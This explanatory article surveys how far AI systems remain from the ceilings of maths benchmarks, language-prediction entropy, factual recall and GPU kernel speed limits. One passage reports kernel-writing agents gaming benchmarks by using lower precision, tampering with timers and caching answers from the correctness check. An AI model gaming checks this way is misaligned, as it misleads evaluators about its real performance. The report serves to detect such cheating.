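When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%. On the corrected version of the test, The Decoder reports scores of about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. That is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Soon afterwards, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated.

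Corrections to the answer key explain only part of this rise, because 5% was far below even a ceiling of 62%. OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't account for the score, unless its arrangement with Epoch AI has changed. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions, but Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Even if all seven deleted problems were among those 20, at least 13 are left, and Astra missed at most one of them.

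Tier 4 now has almost no headroom, but mathematics has plenty. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 that Bloom considered especially difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

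Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one with a counterexample that cost $218 to find and the other with a proof that cost $247. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. With zero as the baseline and 68 solutions as the ceiling, Astra had 97% headroom on these problems, compared with 2.4% on Tier 4. The ceiling of 68 is an assumption, because a mathematical statement can be neither provable nor disprovable from the standard axioms.

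Problems whose known solutions are longer than a single answer fall in between. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages each. Astra got seven right. The comparison with the other two tests is rough, because there were only ten problems and expert reviewers rather than a computer judged the proofs. Still, the same model scored 98% on problems with a short checkable answer, 70% on problems with a known proof, and 3% on problems that nobody had solved.

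The Erdős score also understates what Astra can do, because translating an argument into Lean can be more work than finding it. For example, another OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the original proof could cite.

Astra solved three more of the problems with a larger budget, in further attempts outside the benchmark's rules. Every successful attempt at those three cost more than $300. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on computing in total to get the five solutions, and most of the other problems remained unsolved after two to five attempts each.

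*Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news article, reports a similar success rate for AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that also writes proofs in Lean. It solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Those 353 problems were chosen much less selectively, and many Erdős problems are open mainly because few people have tried them, so the two percentages don't show that the systems are equally good.

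By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 benchmark problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That left 51 problems (75%) unsolved less than three months after Bloom chose them. The count includes problems solved by anyone using any method, so it isn't a score for any model. Outsiders also don't know how many attempts failed or what the successful ones cost.

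The most impressive result so far is even harder to express as a percentage. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, and every program accepted it. El País (Uruguay)'s *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT later confirmed that the statement it proves is the intended one. Mathematicians are still working out why the proof succeeds. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, expects this to be long and difficult,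 according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

This is very strong evidence about what a mathematician and an AI system can do together at their best. It provides little evidence about how often Claude would solve a hard problem alone on a fixed budget, which is what the Erdős benchmark measures. An AI system can have a low average score and still help produce an extraordinary result. Before the announcement, experienced forecasters had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026.

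AI is also far from the limit on paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 jobs that clients had given to freelancers, with the original files and the product that the client accepted. Because a person completed every job, 100% is attainable. El País (Uruguay) reports that in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25% of the jobs and Claude Opus 5.5 on 21.25%.

### Scores that depend on the software around the model

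Epoch AI argues that writers of new reasoning tests must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who can outperform the models. The Erdős benchmark does without such experts. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, does without text-only questions. It consists of small game-like puzzles without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

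OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. The same model scored 62.7% with a different *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. The higher score comes from a version adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as ASCII.jp explains. Astra therefore has about 37 percentage points left to gain with the Standard harness and 0.1 with the adapted one.

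Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher score because rival developers can't use the adapted harness. That is a good reason to prefer 62.7% when comparing models. But the higher score is more relevant to how well a machine can do the task, provided the harness contains no hints about the puzzles. The test set-up makes the model forget its reasoning after every move, a handicap that people who play the games don't have.

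Harnesses can also change the cost. Astra alone solved seven of First Proof's ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A headroom figure for an AI system therefore needs to include the budget.

A model can score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without playing perfectly. Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, so human efficiency is not the limit. The puzzles involve no chance, so each has a shortest solution that a search could find in principle. Comparing Astra's action counts with those solutions would show how much it could still improve once the official score is near its maximum.

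### Running out of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them in hours, a scale with no maximum score. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

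In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Hours have no upper limit, but METR's tasks only go up to a certain length. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR already had to correct its modelling assumptions in March, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Longer tasks would solve the problem for a while, but METR would need skilled people to spend several days on each one to find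 out how long it takes.

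## Predicting text and recalling facts: limits set by language and data

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. The average error per token over a large amount of text is the *cross-entropy loss*. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

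No model can reach a loss of zero, because writers aren't fully predictable. If half of all writers would continue a sentence with "table" and half with "counter", the best possible predictor gives each word 50% and has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A predictor that gave "table" 90% and "counter" 10% would have an average loss of 1.20 nats. The loss of the best possible predictor is the *entropy* of the text, which is the irreducible error of this task. Any loss above that comes from the difference between a model's probabilities and the true ones.

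The entropy that limits prediction depends on the context available to the predictor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides this entropy into a part that extra context would remove and a subjective part that would remain whatever the context. Knowing who wrote a letter, for example, makes some of its wording easier to predict.

### People guessing letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. He had someone guess the next character in passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, choosing from 26 letters and a space, until the guess was right. When the person could see about 100 preceding characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

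The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the text. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from the numbers alone. Most of the numbers are ones, so the list is much easier to compress than the letters. If q_i is the share of characters that took i guesses, the entropy F of the next character lies between two limits:

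Σ i(q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Shannon estimated a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.76 if all 27 characters were equally likely. He warned that his samples were small and that he had proved the lower limit only for a perfect guesser, though rough calculations made him fairly confident that it held anyway.

In Claude Shannon's game of guessing the next character in a text, the only guesser was his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). For that paper, 683 people played the game online with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their 172,954 predictions, extrapolated to unlimited context, gave an estimate of 1.22 bits per character. This estimate is based on the upper bound, so the true entropy may be lower if people miss patterns that a better guesser would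 use.

People miss much of what is predictable in text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token of web pages and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. (Letters are easier to guess than tokens, because the rest of a half-finished word is often obvious.) Even a model with 125 million *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, beat every player. Part of the gap came from the odd way models split text into tokens, and it narrowed considerably when only whole words counted. But in a second experiment, people judged how likely one of two candidate tokens was, and their estimated loss was again worse than that of small models.

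Researchers therefore now use models as the guessers. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the loss per character on web pages and Wikipedia keeps falling as a model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at around 100. The loss on poems does seem to level off, at a much higher value. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.56 nats per token on short stories from Reddit, less on children's stories and more on poetry. English therefore has no single entropy, and a measured loss is only an upper limit on the entropy of the text tested.

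### The floor in a scaling law

To estimate the floor itself, researchers train models of many sizes and extrapolate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the estimated entropy of the text. The formula describes one way of training, and an ideal learner might need far less text.

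Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Newer models have long overtaken it, but it shows how fragile an estimated floor can be. The printed constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give:

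| | Floor E | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 constants | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The 2022 constants and the refit predict almost the same loss, but the refit lowers the estimated distance to the floor by more than a third, from 0.247 to 0.157 nats. It also lowers the estimated share of this avoidable loss caused by limited training, from two thirds to about half.

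The refit is more trustworthy, even though Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct 240 data points from the colours in a published chart. The 2022 fitting program had stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding the printed constants worsened the fit to the data even more, but it explains little of the change in headroom, since the unrounded 2022 constants still give a gap of 0.227. The refit's estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, so if the predicted loss stays at 1.97, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.22.

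Even with a better fitting program, the formula's predictions far beyond the data remain uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for every version of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves far beyond the data, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the fitted runs and the predicted ones grew.

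The choice of formula can matter even more. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219, and a more flexible formula gave a floor of zero. In a later test with a larger training budget, the best model had a loss of 0.254. The avoidable share of that loss was 14% under the Chinchilla formula and 100% under the flexible one. The flexible formula had predicted the loss better, but a floor of zero is hard to believe, because it would mean that an ideal model could predict every variable name and comment in a program it had never seen.

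A fitted floor may not be the entropy of the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that the floor changed with the training data, and was lower for most mixtures containing machine-written text than for ordinary web pages alone. The entropy of the test text can't depend on the training data, so these floors are limits of particular training recipes. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) makes a similar point about model designs. Two designs that predict the same text must have the same floor, and fitting a separate floor to each can make the floors reflect differences unrelated to entropy.

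*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) puts the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The estimate is for web pages from August 2026, which most of the models tested could not have seen in training. A byte is about one character of English, so this is roughly 0.46 bits per character. That is below Shannon's lower limit of 0.6, but the two don't contradict each other, because the models read different text from the people in Shannon's experiment and saw much more of it before each prediction. The headroom is still very uncertain, since a model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.14 above the floor.

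We can also show that some loss is avoidable without knowing the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the predictions of several similar models. If the combination has a lower loss than the models have on average, at least that much of their average loss was avoidable. This gives only a minimum for the headroom, because it doesn't detect mistakes that all the models share. I would trust such a minimum more than any fitted floor, because it is a measured improvement.

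### Small gaps in loss and large gaps in ability

Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability, so a gap of 0.157 nats out of 1.97 doesn't mean Chinchilla had almost mastered language. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher, a larger model trained on less text with the same amount of computing power. Yet the two models' predicted losses differ by only 0.06 nats with the 2022 constants, and by 0.03 with the refit. With the refit, Chinchilla's loss is six times as far from the floor as it is from Gopher's.

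The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. Suppose a worked solution to a maths problem is 1,000 tokens long and ends with a one-token answer. If the probability a model gives to the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, its loss on that token falls by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. Progress in connecting distant parts of a text is also easy to miss. Scheibner and colleagues found that a model in training quickly gets close to its final loss for short contexts but learns to use long ones slowly, and that this later progress has only a small effect on the loss.

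Good prediction doesn't guarantee good planning either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models may beat people at guessing the next token partly because they store more general knowledge. Even a model that predicted web pages as well as possible would not be a perfect source of answers, because people write down false things and the model would predict those too.

### Facts that the training data leaves out

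A model that always answers from memory cannot avoid some factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on these errors from the share of questions whose answers appear exactly once in the training data. They build on a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed.

If a model's training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays in random order, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people the model has never read about. This is because the last statement has a 200 in 1,000 chance of being about someone who appears nowhere else, and who was therefore new at that point. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts, so the model can only guess the ones it hasn't seen, and it will nearly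 always be wrong. Its error rate across all the further questions is therefore at least about 20%, unless it sometimes says that it doesn't know. The model may well remember some of the birthdays it saw once, which are counted only to estimate how often it will be asked about ones it never saw.

The first version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), assumes that the training data contains no false statements and that its items are drawn independently from the same source. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. *Innovation* (2026) sets out two further conditions: true statements are rare among the plausible ones, and no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. The bound sets no limit once the training data is large enough relative to the number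 of plausible statements missing from it.

The bound's most important condition in practice is that the facts are independent. It doesn't cover questions whose answers a model can work out, such as the capital of a fictional country from a story or the sum of two numbers it has never seen together. It also doesn't limit a system that is allowed to look things up or decline to answer. In the example, a model that remembered every birthday it had read could answer about 80% of the questions correctly and avoid errors on the rest by saying it doesn't know.

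### How much a model can store

A model has limited capacity, so it may not store every fact in its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training models on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so anything a model gets right beyond chance must come from memory. The amount that models memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

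Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models, cites an earlier result of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels. Each figure is the most that one kind of model stored under one kind of training, so the true capacity could be higher. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits, but no training method is known to come close to that limit.

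At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of Chinchilla's size could hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. At a loss of 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token, storing the exact wording of its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take about 3.9 trillion bits, even using the model to compress them. The model could therefore memorise about 6% of the text word for word, if the measured capacity holds for models that large. Facts take much less space than exact wording, but storing many of them still requires a large model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a free online database, even if it saw each fact 100 times.

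### Written and undiscovered knowledge

A model could in principle score 100% on a test of factual recall, because somebody has already written down every answer. Its storage capacity limits how close it can get from memory alone, but a search engine can supply much of the rest. Neither a search engine nor a larger model can supply a birthday that nobody recorded.

A model can't recall knowledge that nobody has yet, because no text contains it. Some of this knowledge, such as the proofs of open mathematical problems, follows from what people already know, so a model could find it by reasoning without any new data. But nobody can deduce all the side effects of a new drug from existing papers, so someone has to test it on patients.

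## Fast programs: measuring code against the limits of the chip

A *kernel* is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a processor, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Running an AI model means running one kernel after another, so faster kernels make the model cheaper to use. Researchers can calculate a minimum running time for a kernel from the chip's specifications, whereas they can only estimate the entropy of English.

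Two properties of the chip matter. Its peak speed is the most arithmetic operations it can do per second, and its bandwidth is the most data it can move per second between main memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. A kernel has to do all of its arithmetic and move all of its data. At best both happen at the same time, and the slower of the two sets the limit:

minimum time = max(operations / peak speed, bytes moved / bandwidth)

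Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations and move 10^13 bytes per second. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers in the ordinary way takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions for each of the 10^8 numbers in the result, or 2 × 10^12 operations in total. At peak speed that takes 2 milliseconds. If each number takes up two bytes, reading both tables and writing the result moves 6 × 10^8 bytes, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. The minimum time is therefore 2 milliseconds.

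Adding the two tables moves just as much data but needs only 10^8 operations, which take 0.0001 milliseconds. Moving the data therefore sets the minimum time of 0.06 milliseconds, and even a perfect kernel uses less than 0.2% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. A programmer who looked only at that percentage would wrongly conclude that the kernel could run much faster.

Programmers can reduce the data movement by combining steps. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with two multiplications in a row on NVIDIA's H100 chip. If each multiplication has its own kernel, the first kernel writes its result to memory and the second reads it back. Together they move 2.03 megabytes, which takes at least 1.00 microseconds. A single "fused" kernel keeps the intermediate result on the chip and moves only 0.99 megabytes. The arithmetic then takes longer than moving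 the data, and the minimum total time falls to 0.82 microseconds.

### A benchmark built on the limit

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) turned this calculation into a benchmark for NVIDIA's B200 chip. ("SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit.) The benchmark has 235 problems from 124 AI models that handle language, images, sound and video. A language model picked out 7,400 pieces of calculation from the models' code, and the researchers chose a varied set of these. The problems consist of 94 single operations, 82 groups of operations to fuse, 33 problems with low-precision numbers, and 26 from an earlier benchmark.

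A tool called SOLAR derives the limits. It traces a program to find its operations and the sizes of its tables, translates each operation into a standard notation, and then counts the arithmetic and the data. A language model helps with the translation, which the tool checks by running the original and the translation and comparing the results. Ordinary, predictable software does the counting. That seems wise, because in *SOLAR*'s tests, a language model asked for the limits directly got 83% of 270 problems right but only 38% of those that covered larger parts of an AI model. Of its 46 errors, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

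One problem, from a language model called Jamba, multiplies two tables and adds a third. It takes about 54 billion operations on 126 megabytes of data. The B200 could move the data in about 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the limit is 0.06 milliseconds.

The benchmark compares a kernel's time T_k with the limit T_min and with the time T_b of a baseline program:

score = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

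A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The score equals 1/(1 + h), where h is the kernel's headroom, measured in time. For example, if the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 60 has a headroom of 20% and scores 0.83.

NVIDIA's own agents, AI systems that write, test and revise code by themselves, got a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to a headroom of 37%. The baseline was code written in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The agents' solutions then became the new, harder baseline, so later scores aren't comparable with 0.732.

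On 11 November 2026, a system from Amazon led the three public rankings that it had entered. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, report these results, which NVIDIA's site timed:

| Problems | Score | Speedup over the baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Factor still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.0 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Fused operations | 0.819 | 3.6 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
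| Low precision | 0.910 | 9.2 | about 38 | about 4.1 |

The low-precision kernels have the highest score but are furthest from the limit. A kernel that runs ten times faster than its baseline can save at most another 10% of the baseline's time, wherever the limit is, so it scores 0.92 even if the limit is another factor of ten away. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit, and they designed the score to take both into account, but for large speedups it mostly reflects the speedup. How many times faster the kernel could still run is a better measure of distance, as it is for other physical speed limits.

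Some kernels get fast times by cheating. NVIDIA's checks rejected 589 (14.5%) of its own agents' submissions. The most common trick was using less precise numbers than the problem required. Other kernels tampered with the timer, or stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. A calculated limit can expose some cheating, since a kernel that does all the required work can't beat it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) flags any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than the limit. But most of the cheating kernels it found were too slow for this test to catch.

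### Faster than the experts, far from the limit

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip designer Arm compared agents with human experts. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KERNELSHIFT*, collected 99 kernels for Arm processors from four software libraries. An agent starts from plain, slow code and can compile, test or inspect its work up to 40 times. The team compared the result with the library's own expert version and calculated how close both come to the hardware limit on one processor, Amazon's Graviton3:

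| Library | Kernels | Plain code | Experts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn (mostly image models) | 23 | 1.6% | 6.8% | 18.6% |
| llama.cpp (language models) | 26 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 15.6% |
| SIMD Loops (general calculations) | 21 | 17.4% | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| KleidiAI (Arm's hand-tuned kernels) | 6 | 1.5% | 42.9% | 30.1% |

Each percentage is the minimum time divided by the actual time, so a kernel at 50% takes twice the minimum. The team timed only the expert kernels for this comparison and calculated the agents' percentages from how fast their kernels ran relative to the expert ones.

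An agent that beats a reference has shown that the reference could be improved, but its own code may still be far from the limit. On ncnn, the best agent's kernels were 2.7 times as fast as the experts' but still took more than five times the minimum time. Arm's engineers got much closer to the limit with KleidiAI, and no agent matched them on average, although that comparison includes only six kernels.

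The individual kernels fit this explanation. In llama.cpp, the expert version of one simple operation was 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' versions were typically six times as fast as the expert version. On some of the library's matrix multiplications, the expert versions were 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' versions reached 57% to 69% of the experts' speed. Across 79 kernels, the more the experts had gained over plain code, the less the agents tended to gain over the experts (rank correlation −0.69).

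Nobody has shown that a kernel can reach 100%. KleidiAI reaches about 43% on those six calculations, so at least that much is possible, but part of the remaining gap may be impossible for any program to close. The agents' figures also depend on how many steps they are allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced kernels 23% to 25% faster with 100 steps than with 40. Most of the extra gain came from completely rewriting a few kernels.

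Agents do worse when the hardware is unfamiliar. Apple's M4 chip has newer instructions that work on whole blocks of a table at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna reached 14% of the experts' speed on this chip with only the older instructions, and 9% when it could also use the new ones. It often wrote faulty or slow code with the new instructions. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 used the block instructions in 15 of its 18 final kernels, and came within 6% of the expert version on one of them.

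Faster kernels also don't speed up a whole model by the same factor. In a separate experiment, agents wrote kernels for two language models, and these kernels were about 1.5 times as fast as llama.cpp's. With them, the models processed prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, but generated answers only 4% to 10% faster. Generation depends more on memory bandwidth and on other operations that the agents hadn't replaced.

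### Using the limit to direct the work

Most of the gain from this kind of search comes early. In Amazon's system, the first 2% of candidate kernels produced 81% of the total improvement. Problems that received many attempts tended to improve less, partly because many of those attempts went to hard problems with little room left to improve. From late October, Amazon's engineers also assigned more agents to problems where they were just behind the leading competitor. This is a sensible way to win a ranking, but it doesn't account for how much faster the kernels could still become.

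Hari and colleagues tested whether the distance to the limit is a better guide. They gave agents built on three OpenAI models 40 attempts at each of 59 problems on an H100. Afterwards they replayed the records to see what would have happened under two stopping rules. One rule drops a problem once the best kernel beats PyTorch and its time is close enough to the limit:

best time ≤ (1 + ε) × minimum time

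The other drops a problem when the kernel already beats PyTorch and a set number of attempts in a row have brought no improvement.

For the strongest model, GPT-5.2, stopping within 25% of the limit would have saved 15% of the tokens and kept 99.6% of the average speedup. Stopping at twice the minimum time would have saved 20% and kept 97%, and stopping at four times the minimum would have saved 42% and kept 90%. With both rules combined, the best settings saved 19% to 43% of the tokens in nine set-ups while keeping at least 95% of the speedup.

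These savings are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 48 combinations of settings for each set-up after seeing the results. The same settings might do worse on new problems. The rule about attempts without improvement also doesn't require knowing the limit. That rule accounted for most of the savings for the weakest model, GPT-5-mini, whose kernels rarely got near the limit. Changing ε made hardly any difference for this model, while stopping after four attempts without improvement saved about 30% of the tokens. Because this was a replay, no agent used the saved tokens on other problems. The study shows that the limit can help to identify wasted effort, but it doesn't measure how much faster the other kernels would have become with a larger budget.

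In another part of the experiment, agents did use the limit while they worked. They listed ideas for improving a kernel, estimated the speedup s from each, and ranked the ideas by

s^(1 + max(0, log10(g/5))) / (implementation risk × performance risk)

Here g is the kernel's current time divided by the minimum time. The exponent is 1 when g is 5 or less and 2 when g is 50. At g = 50, an idea expected to give a fourfold speedup therefore counts 16 times as much as one expected to give none. This makes agents favour ambitious changes when the kernel is far from the limit and safer ones when it is close.

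All the agents in this comparison wrote their kernels in a compact programming language the researchers had designed for them. The guided procedure raised the average speedup over PyTorch from 1.27 to 1.56 for GPT-5-mini and from 1.69 to 2.07 for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.85 without the procedure and 2.79 with it. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the limit itself, since the procedure also made agents plan and take notes. When the researchers removed the step that analyses the limit, GPT-5-mini's speedup fell from 1.56 to 1.20. But a repeat of the full procedure with slightly different instructions reached only 1.22, so chance or the wording of the instructions could explain the drop.

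The fastest honest kernels for each problem, across all the runs, had an average speedup of 3.91. At the limit the average would be 7.46, so these kernels were still slower than the limit by a factor of about 1.9.

### What the limit leaves out

The formula gives a minimum time for one list of operations on one chip. It assumes that each piece of data crosses between memory and the arithmetic circuits only once. The on-chip memory is often too small for that, so some data has to cross repeatedly. *SOLAR* includes a version of the calculation that accounts for these repeated transfers, which can raise the minimum time up to tenfold. Without that correction, a kernel can seem to have room for a speedup that no programmer could achieve.

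The limit can also be too pessimistic. Arithmetic is faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so a kernel can beat a limit calculated for 32 bits if the less precise answer is good enough. Some calculations contain unnecessary work. In one test problem, the program does a large multiplication and several other steps, then subtracts a number from itself, so the result is always zero. Agents found they could skip everything and write zeros. Hari and colleagues excluded the problem because it no longer tested what they had intended, although the shortcut gives the right answer.

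Even the order of the steps affects how much arithmetic a program does. Suppose A and B are tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and C is a single column of 1,000. Calculating A × B first and then multiplying by C takes about a billion multiplications. Calculating B × C first and then multiplying A by the result gives the same answer with two million. *SOLAR* identifies a smaller saving in a component of DeepSeek's language models, where reordering the multiplications cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 2.04.

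Nobody knows the least arithmetic needed to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to larger matrices by splitting them into quarters, then splitting those quarters, and so on, reduces the total to about n^2.81. By 2024, mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, but with methods that save work only on matrices far too large to use in practice. Any method must use all the entries, so it needs at least on the order of n² steps, and as of 2024 nobody had proved a substantially higher minimum.

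AI systems have found some improvements for small matrices. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices using 49 multiplications. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, the company's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and revise programs, found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Applied recursively to 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, this method would use about 13% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

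AI chips mostly use the ordinary method anyway, because the alternatives need extra additions and data movement and can lose accuracy. AlphaEvolve had a more immediate effect by improving how an existing kernel divides up large multiplications. Google DeepMind reported that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini training time by 1%.

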